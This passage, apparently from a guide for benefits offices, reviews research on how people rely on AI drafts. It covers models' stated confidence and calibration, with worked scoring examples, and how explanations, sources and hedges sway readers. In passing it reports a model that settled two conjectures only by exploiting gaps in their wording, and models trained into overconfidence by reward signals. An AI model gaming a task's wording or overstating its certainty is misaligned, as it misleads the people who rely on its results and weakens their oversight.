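On familiar cases, participants did worse than the AI in every condition, even when they could see its predictions. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but participants never did significantly better than the AI. In the two tasks about defendants, people working alone were less accurate on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, but the AI's accuracy fell further, so the smaller gap doesn't show that people judged these cases better.

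In those two tasks, participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases, including when it was wrong. This doesn't necessarily show that they doubted the AI, because agreement only meant giving the same answer, and in three of the six conditions participants couldn't see its predictions while judging. In the profession task, they agreed with the AI more often on the unfamiliar biographies. The results therefore don't support relying on people to become more cautious whenever a case is unfamiliar.

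Some participants could change details of a case and see how the prediction changed. They were more likely to find the AI's help useful in the tasks about defendants, but they weren't more accurate. The participants were not judges, and the classifier was far simpler than today's language models, so these numbers don't show how a benefits officer would perform.

The table is also relevant to the common proposal to send unfamiliar cases to people. Gao and colleagues developed a system that uses detectors trained on past cases to identify new ones that look different and pass them to a human decision-maker. They argue that people can often adapt to new situations, and cite a study in which people set better prices than algorithms for quotes with unique characteristics. But in Liu, Lai and Tan's profession task, giving the short biographies to people without AI help would have lowered accuracy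 from 76.6 to 68.4 percent. For young defendants awaiting trial, giving the cases to people would have made almost no difference. Passing an unfamiliar case to a person helps only if that person knows more about it than the system does, or can find out more. The participants in this experiment could not find out more, as an officer might by telephoning the applicant.

*Warnings and Endorsements* considers how much people should correct an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, they would correct predictions more for unusual cases than for typical ones. The researchers hypothesise that people's corrections differ too little between the two. A benefits officer who spent five minutes on every draft, however unusual the case, would make a similar mistake.

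### Consultants beyond the model's ability

A task can look familiar to users and still be one that a model handles badly. In a well-known experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, a model released in 2023. On tasks within what the researchers called the frontier of the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 worked 25 percent faster. The researchers had also chosen in advance a task that resembled ordinary consulting work but that the model handled badly. On this task, consultants with the model were again faster than those without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo summarises the study, as do Blanchard and colleagues.

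A task can be beyond a model's ability even when its training data included many similar problems. For a reviewer, the effect is much the same as if the task were absent from the training data, because good results on neighbouring tasks give a misleading idea of how the model will do on this one. The consultants' task looked like ordinary work, so the signs in the earlier table might not have helped them.

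Lijo argues that the experiment doesn't show that participants checked very little because they trusted the model too much. It compared people who had the model with people who didn't, rather than people who trusted it too much with people who judged its accuracy correctly. Someone who knew the model was unreliable might also have checked very little if a mistake had few consequences for them. He suggests two experiments that could separate these explanations, one that varies the stakes and one that tells participants the model's error rate on the task.

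Newer models may well handle that task, but the finding still matters to a reviewer because people using a capable model did worse than people without it on a task that seemed suitable for it.

### Telling people where a system tends to fail

If reviewers can't easily recognise the weak areas themselves, an office can tell them what those areas are. General warnings seem to do little. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment in which medical students saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The notice did not change how far they followed the model's diagnostic advice. In another study, measures that drew attention to the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

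More specific information looks more promising. In a study summarised in the same review, Cabrera and colleagues gave some participants descriptions of the kinds of cases on which an AI system tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, these descriptions helped participants detect errors and rely on the system appropriately. Reviewers can use such descriptions to decide which cases to check, whereas a general warning makes every answer look equally doubtful.

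Few studies have tested this idea. Blanchard and colleagues note that experiments usually keep the subject matter the same throughout, for example by using only medical questions, so they can't show whether people check answers more closely because they recognise a subject as risky. An office could learn more by telling its officers about one area where the system is weak, then measuring how many errors they catch in that area and elsewhere. It would also need to count false alarms and check whether officers became careless about cases the description didn't mention.

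Officers will also form their own impressions from the errors they see. Anthis and colleagues tested whether people's impressions depend on whether the errors are on easy or hard tasks. They showed each of 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The researchers controlled which attempts failed, so the experiment measured people's reactions, not the accuracy of a particular model. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complicated diagrams.

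Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). Easy errors had a small effect on people's answers to a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be. Earlier studies had also found that people rated a system as less accurate after errors on easy tasks, so these errors may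 affect people's opinions of a system differently from their use of it.

The bids also changed less than the tool's record did. For someone who cares only about the average gain, a bid of 27 cents for a 50-cent reward implies a 54 percent chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42 percent. The implied chance fell by 12 percentage points, while the success rate participants had seen fell by 40 points, from 90 to 50 percent. Part of this difference could be explained by risk aversion, which lowers bids, and by the fact that participants had to write their own instructions in the second phase, which gave them reason to expect a different success rate.

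These averages don't show whether participants bid less for the kind of diagram they had seen fail. A benefits officer needs to distinguish between kinds of case. If the system has failed on three seasonal incomes, the officer should check seasonal incomes more closely, not become slightly more doubtful about every draft. Anthis and colleagues cite research which found that people often can't predict how an AI will perform on one task from an example of its performance on another, so the office shouldn't leave officers to work out the pattern from memory.

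A useful note beside a draft would give the kind of case, the audit result and what to check. For example, it could read "Irregular income: 10 of 100 audited drafts were wrong. Check the period that each payment covers." The note should also give the audit date and the model version, because a new income limit or a new model could make the figures out of date.

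## Reading the model's own statements of confidence

An audit gives the error rate for a kind of case, but it doesn't show which drafts are wrong. The model's stated confidence might help identify them. Suppose the housing draft ends with "eligible, confidence 95 percent". Before relying on that figure, the officer needs to know where it came from and how often drafts with similar figures have been right.

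### Percentages, hedges and token probabilities

A model's "confidence" can mean a percentage it writes, a hedge in its prose, or a probability that software calculates from its output.

A model writes "95 percent" the way it writes the rest of the draft, by choosing likely next tokens (words or word fragments). *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have therefore learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do. Models do tend to choose round figures, as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked 11 models to predict people's ages at death. Models without reasoning training stated their confidence as a multiple of 5 percent 91 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for reasoning models.

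Hedges such as "the household appears to be eligible" are harder to check against results, because nobody has set how often an answer with "appears" should be right. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses with hedges such as "maybe" because they had no rule for scoring them. Even inaccurate hedges can affect how readers judge an answer.

A model calculates token probabilities as it produces the text. The probability of "eligible" shows how likely that word was, given everything before it. If the draft has just stated that $1,850 is below the limit, "eligible" will probably score close to 100 percent, even if the third person has moved out. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found this problem in small open models solving mathematics questions. The probability of the final answer was a poor guide, but the average probability over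 the whole working was better, because small differences between right and wrong solutions added up.

A reviewer can always see the hedges in an answer, and can see a confidence percentage if the office asks the system for one. Token probabilities are usually unavailable because many commercial suppliers restrict access to them. The percentage is therefore the signal an office is most likely to be able to use.

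### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose an office has checked five drafts:

| Draft | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Right |
| B | 90% | Right |
| C | 90% | Wrong |
| D | 80% | Right |
| E | 70% | Wrong |

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.90² + 0.20² + 0.70²) / 5 ≈ 0.27

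A score of zero is perfect, and confident mistakes add the most to the score. Draft C alone accounts for more than half of the total. A system also scores better when it reports its confidence accurately. If it is right 60 percent of the time, it scores 0.24 on average by always writing "60 percent" and 0.33 by always writing "90 percent".

**Calibration error** is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers in each group, weighted by group size. Drafts A, B and C have an average confidence of 91.7 percent, and two of the three (66.7 percent) are right. Drafts D and E have an average confidence of 75 percent, and one of the two (50 percent) is right. Both gaps are 25 percentage points, so the calibration error is also 25 points. Putting D and E in separate groups would raise it to 33 points, so the office should compare calibration errors only when the groups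 are the same.

**AUROC** measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The five drafts form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in four pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

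A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a system can have no calibration error and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If all five drafts had a stated confidence of 60 percent, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would improve from 0.27 to 0.24. But the AUROC would fall to 0.5, and the officer could not tell from the stated confidence which draft to check first.

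### ConfidenceBench

Some recent models score well when they answer short questions. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. Fifty questions each covered physical situations, precise calculations, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered the set three times.

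Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, although all five answered more than half of the questions correctly. The table lists the two best models, the two worst and the one person who took the test. The last column shows what each would have scored by always giving their overall accuracy as their confidence.

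| | Correct answers | Brier score | Score if confidence never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Variation in confidence was quite informative for the best models but harmful for Flash-Lite. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either around 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent, and they had little connection with whether its answers were right. Flash-Lite was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so an office can't assume that a newer model will be better calibrated.

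The test is small, and the human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute for each question. The best models beat this person by only 0.002, which is less than the models' scores vary between runs, so the test doesn't show that models are better calibrated than people. One author wrote all the questions, which are in English and remain private. The scores also may not carry over to a draft benefits decision, which doesn't come with four options to choose from as the test questions do.

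### Confidence on unsolved problems

A newer model did much worse on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. On August 12, 2026, it gave a probability for each, and by September 1 it had tried them all. The researchers checked the successful proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

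They excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and the model had solved two only by exploiting gaps in their wording. Of the remaining 87, it solved nine, or 10.3 percent. Its stated probability of success averaged 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering "50 percent" every time.

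| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Of the eight problems with a stated probability of about 82 percent, three succeeded, or 37.5 percent. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 69 percent. That whole range is below 82 percent, but it is too wide to conclude that a stated 82 percent really means 37.5 percent.

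The model's stated probabilities were more useful for ranking problems than as literal estimates. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done better to start with the problems rated highest. However, this evidence rests on only nine solved problems, and some were related, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

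How the model chose the problems also affects the result. When its ratings contain random errors, keeping only the high ones also selects the overestimates. This wouldn't happen if the ratings were perfectly calibrated, because problems rated at 80 percent would still be solved 80 percent of the time. Suppose every problem has a 40 percent chance of success, and a model rates half of them at 20 percent and half at 60 percent. Its average rating is right, but someone who saw only the ratings above 50 percent would find them 20 points too high and conclude that the model was overconfident.

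The 51-point gap in the study therefore applies to problems the model picked, and may well overstate how overconfident the model is about open problems in general. We also can't tell from the study what a rating of 10 percent would have meant. But an officer who skips the check on high-confidence drafts makes the same kind of selection, so the gap among high ratings is what matters for that decision.

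### When confidence doesn't track correctness

The conjecture ratings at least put the problems in a useful order. In an October case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) found that confidence ratings can fail to do even this. Six models read three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45. Each model had to match each answer to its writer and give its confidence in the match. The 17-year-old's answer was, unexpectedly, the most formal and cautious.

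Lee varied the accompanying information, for example by mentioning that the answers came from a college exam. The table shows accuracy and confidence without this information, and the correlation between the two across all four versions of the matching task. A positive correlation means that the model tended to be more confident when it was right.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
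|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the relationship was weak. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship between confidence and accuracy. The other three models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so an office that sent only their low-confidence answers to a person would have checked the answers that were more likely to be right.

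GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was almost identical to its accuracy, but its confidence figures did not help find the errors. An office that compared only the averages would have called the model well calibrated.

The study can't show how often confidence fails in this way, because all 3,225 responses Lee scored were about the same three texts. If a model misread one text every time while reporting high confidence, that text alone could produce a negative correlation. DeepSeek's confidence also barely varied, so any correlation would be hard to detect. But the result shows that a model can give plausible-looking percentages on a task where they are useless for choosing what to check.

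### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested models from the period of GPT-4o and o3 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty.

In one set, each model guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. It then gave the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent, while the true probability was 9.6 percent. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5 percent, while the true probability was 92.0 percent.

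The models' confidence therefore fell as questions got harder, but not by enough, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The later studies fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about unsolved mathematics, while the matching task was easy for Claude Fable 5, which stated too little confidence.

A model's score on a confidence test also depends on the mix of questions. ConfidenceBench combines calculations that are easy for most models with questions that anyone could only guess at, so a model can score well by telling the two types apart. Drafts of the same kind in a benefits office are much more alike, so it may be harder for a model to tell the good ones from the bad ones.

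The studies also tested different kinds of confidence. In the conjecture study, the model predicted whether it would succeed before it started, while in the other studies it judged an answer it was giving. A confidence figure on a draft is the second kind, so the conjecture study is only indirect evidence about it.

A model's stated confidence can also change with the task and the wording of the request. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was 64 percent on the matching task. On question-answering tasks in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its stated confidence was about 98 percent, and about 82 percent of its answers were right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which prompt wording had large effects and no single way of asking worked best everywhere.

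### How training produces overconfidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This encourages calibrated token probabilities, because the model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If "eligible" follows a certain kind of passage 60 percent of the time, the best probability to assign it is 60 percent.

Later training can undo this. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and developers reward the good ones. Suppose "eligible" is right for 60 percent of files that look the same to the model. The model earns the most reward by answering "eligible" every time, so training pushes the probability of that word towards 100 percent, even though the answer is right only 60 percent of the time. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) describe this sharpening as the main reason reinforcement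 learning makes models overconfident. They argue that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers has a similar effect.

To test the idea, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on seven kinds of question. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, reduced the average calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning and preference training made the confidence less reliable. These results are for confidence measured from the model's output probabilities, not from percentages it wrote in its answers. The training also covered the same kinds of question as the test.

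*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points to that error. The assistants were also worse calibrated than the original models when they wrote their confidence as a percentage.

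A model's overconfidence in an answer depends partly on whether the answer appears to be its own. When researchers presented the same answer as the user's, the models' average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points lower, depending on how it was measured. An office could therefore present a draft as somebody else's work when it asks a model for a confidence percentage. Calibration also improved in these tests, but three out of four of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have helped. An office would have to test the method on its own drafts, since most of those are presumably right.

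Human preferences may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work on reward models, which score answers during training and can give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. A model trained on these scores learns to sound confident.

Rewarding calibration doesn't necessarily fix this. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5 percent had a stated confidence below 50 percent. Confidence was high even on wrong answers. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibrated confidence, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model rarely stated low confidence, so it had little chance to learn when low confidence was right. Training it first on examples from the whole range of confidence improved both measures.

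*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Gemma 3 4B, another small model. The model initially gave near-maximum confidence on almost 98 percent of trivia questions but answered only 57 percent correctly. Its written confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on its token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained information about the model's mistakes that its written percentages did not convey.

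Cacioli's planned fine-tuning used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. In a second attempt, which was not part of the original plan, he added the questions that the model usually got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. However, the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, and its stated confidence was almost always either "5 percent" or "95 percent".

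These experiments used open models, most of them small, so they can't show why a particular commercial model is overconfident, but they suggest that developers can change the behaviour. In Lee's case study, average confidence without background information fell from 86 percent for GPT-4o to 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose from 25 to 63 percent.

### Keeping a local record

Since the meaning of "95 percent" depends on the model and the task, an office has to measure it on its own cases. It can add the stated confidence to the random audit that it uses to estimate the base error rate. Suppose it audits 200 drafts of one kind. The last column applies Lijo's formula for checking time, with the same costs as before:

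| Stated confidence | Drafts | Wrong | Error rate | Best checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 120 | 6 | 5% | 8.9 minutes |
| 85–94% | 60 | 9 | 15% | 14.4 minutes |
| Below 85% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 19.3 minutes |

Here a lower figure means a higher risk, and the AUROC for these groups is about 0.73. If the officers can't check everything at once, they should start with the drafts below 85 percent, which are a tenth of the drafts but contain about a third of the errors. If the audit had shown no such pattern, as in most of Lee's models, the office would do better to ignore the percentages when deciding what to check first.

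The table doesn't justify skipping the top group, which contains about a quarter of the errors. The error rates are also imprecise. With eight errors in 20 drafts, the true rate in the lowest group could plausibly be from 22 to 61 percent. Ranking is therefore a safer first use than treating each figure as a probability, although a small audit can also get the order wrong.

With more data, an office can replace each level of stated confidence with the success rate it has observed at that level. One method, isotonic regression, fits these rates so that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower rate. Ma and colleagues found that it often worked with as few as 50 checked answers. However, they used token probabilities on mathematics questions, and the number of answers needed varied with difficulty. In an office where 5 percent of drafts are wrong, 50 drafts would contain only about two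 or three errors, too few to compare groups. Recalibration also can't make stated confidence better at separating right drafts from wrong ones. If the model gives 95 percent confidence for right and wrong drafts alike, the office can replace that figure with a more accurate one, but every draft will still have the same figure.

A high percentage can't make up for facts the model doesn't have. If nothing in the file shows that the third person has moved out, the model may report 95 percent confidence in an answer that is correct only for three people. The officer still has to check the file for missing and conflicting information. An unfamiliar case needs separate attention, because the office's record may contain nothing like it.

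The office should repeat the audit when the task changes. Ma and colleagues found that recalibration carried over unevenly between sets of questions and between models. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one trained confidence method lost its advantage over others when the questions changed from general trivia to biomedicine. But *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that adjustments fitted on one dataset also improved calibration on the others, and occasionally worked better than adjustments fitted on those datasets themselves. An old record may still be useful for a new kind of case, but the office needs to check some drafts of that kind to find out.

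The audit needs to be repeated when the model or the wording of the request for confidence changes, even if the task stays the same. In Lee's study, average confidence across the four versions of the matching task was 62 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88 percent for DeepSeek V4. A rule to check every answer with confidence below 80 percent would have covered most of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and few of DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek was wrong far more often.

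## How the look of an answer affects its readers

An audit can show how often a model's "95 percent" answers have been right, but the officer who opens the housing draft also reacts to its style. Readers may trust the draft more or less depending on its length, whether it explains its reasoning or links to the payslip, and whether it begins "I'm not sure, but". These features are useful to a reviewer only if they also help separate right answers from wrong ones. A feature that raises trust in both equally makes readers surer without helping them catch more errors.

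### The gap between model confidence and reader confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty its answers convey to readers. They tested three models, all since replaced by newer ones. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

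For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option, relative to the other three. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Each model also explained its answer in writing. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the questions and explanations without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

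The table compares how well the two kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Model confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at judging the models' answers, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about errors that their explanations did not convey. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

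The study's design partly explains the size of the gap. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, which may have made that confidence look more informative than it would be on ordinary questions. Most participants also lacked specialist knowledge, so they had little besides the text to judge by. An officer who knows the rule and has the file open should do better.

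A larger and more recent experiment also found that readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). In June 2025, 5,151 adults in the United States each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about the care of a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The right and wrong versions had almost the same wording and layout. The wrong plant advice was to water every day, the wrong calculation multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong starting dose was five times too high.

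Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63, on a five-point scale. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a right answer would be rated higher than a wrong one about 55 percent of the time. Different people rated the two versions, which makes the comparison less precise. Still, participants who also saw a confidence signal showed no sign of being better at spotting the wrong calculation than the wrong dose, although anyone could have redone the calculation.

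### Fluency, length and precise detail

Fluency can't have helped Warren and colleagues' participants tell right answers from wrong ones, because both were equally fluent. How much fluency adds to trust is less certain. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, argue from earlier psychology research that readers who lack time or knowledge rely on superficial signs such as fluency. This is plausible, but neither team varied fluency on its own. A proper test would give readers the same content in smooth and clumsy prose.

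The evidence on length is better. In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The shortest versions, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But the extra text didn't help them find errors. Their average AUROC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may write persuasive explanations because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer,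 more detailed explanations.

A two-page housing draft might therefore reassure the officer more than a two-line one. But if the extra text explains the income limit and not who lives in the flat, it gives the officer no more reason to think the third person still lives there.

The effect of precise detail is harder to assess because longer answers usually contain more of it, so part of the length effect could come from detail. The closest evidence is about precise statements of confidence and doesn't show how readers respond to precise facts within an answer. Most of the eight AI users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, participants initially trusted answers with percentages slightly less than answers with labels.

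Precision alone shouldn't make an answer more reassuring, because an exact claim can't be more likely to be right than a vaguer one that follows from it. If a household's income is exactly $1,850, for example, it is also under $2,000. The advantage of the exact figure is that the officer can check it against a payslip.

### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional AI system, and weren't supposed to search the internet themselves. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity AI, a search engine based on language models. Four of Theta's eight answers were wrong.

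Right and wrong answers each came in four forms: alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The table's last column averages the correct decisions on right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
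| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without any extras, participants followed wrong ones more often than right ones. The wrong answers tended to sound more plausible because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

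Participants also treated missing explanations and sources as a warning. In written comments, 28 people said they had rejected an answer because it had no explanation, and 29 because it had no sources. In this experiment those were poor reasons, because the researchers had removed explanations and sources from right and wrong answers equally.

**Opening the links.** A source can reveal an error only if someone reads it, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The table shows how often people reached the correct answer:

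| | AI answer was right | AI answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources available | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources available but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Most of the benefit appeared when people opened a source, although people who chose to do so may have been more careful anyway. Even when they opened one, they followed the wrong answer in nearly two-thirds of cases. Most participants skipped this check, although people spent only about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source.

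People describe their own checking more favourably. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 regular AI users in the United States, about 95 percent said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. Although the two studies asked different questions of different people, an office should still count how often officers open the links rather than ask them.

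The links in the experiment were also better than a reviewer can always expect. Kim and colleagues found that the links were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. The researchers cite other work in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made claims that the sources didn't support. A bad link can still reassure someone who doesn't open it, since several participants in the experiment said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

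Even a good source supports only the claims it covers. In the housing draft, a link to the payslip would not show who lives in the flat.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 right ones did. In one, the AI answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then said that about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people live there, which is roughly half. Participants followed 69.7 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3 percent of those whose explanations were consistent.

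A contradiction is much better evidence of an error than length or fluency, but about seven in ten readers followed the answer despite one. There were only three contradictions, and the researchers did not plant them, so the questions themselves could explain some of the difference. The researchers also got the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify wrong answers, so explanations of ordinary mistakes may contradict themselves more or less often.

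### Hedges and confidence labels

Readers respond strongly to expressions of doubt when they have little other information to judge an answer by. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose whether to rely on a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up. Nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 96 percent relied on one that began "I am certain it's".

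The phrases in between had less predictable effects. "I'm pretty sure it's" persuaded 52 percent of readers and "I'm pretty certain it's" persuaded 80 percent. All the listed figures are multiples of 4 percent, so each phrase probably had about 25 readers, and even this gap could be due to chance.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work in which people relied on plain answers, with no wording to show confidence or doubt, even more than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely put their confidence into words unless asked. An officer may therefore read a plain "eligible" as confident, although nobody asked the model how sure it was.

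A hedge can lower trust in a correct answer as well as a wrong one. Warren and colleagues attached high or low confidence signals to answers regardless of whether they were right. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being right did, and the effect was no different for wrong answers. They also cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

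The signals had a small effect here, perhaps because each participant saw only one answer. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments judged 40 answers each and could compare the wording. They were much less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure".

People may also disagree about what confidence means. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

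Hedges can still help if they lead people to check. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment on medical questions that compared first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", with impersonal ones, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The 404 participants could use any other resources. Half of the AI system's answers were wrong. In the groups that saw hedges, a randomly chosen half of the answers had one.

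| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% (gave the same answer by chance or from their own research) | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They restored most of the accuracy that people had lost by using an AI that didn't hedge, but did not make people more accurate than those who had no AI.

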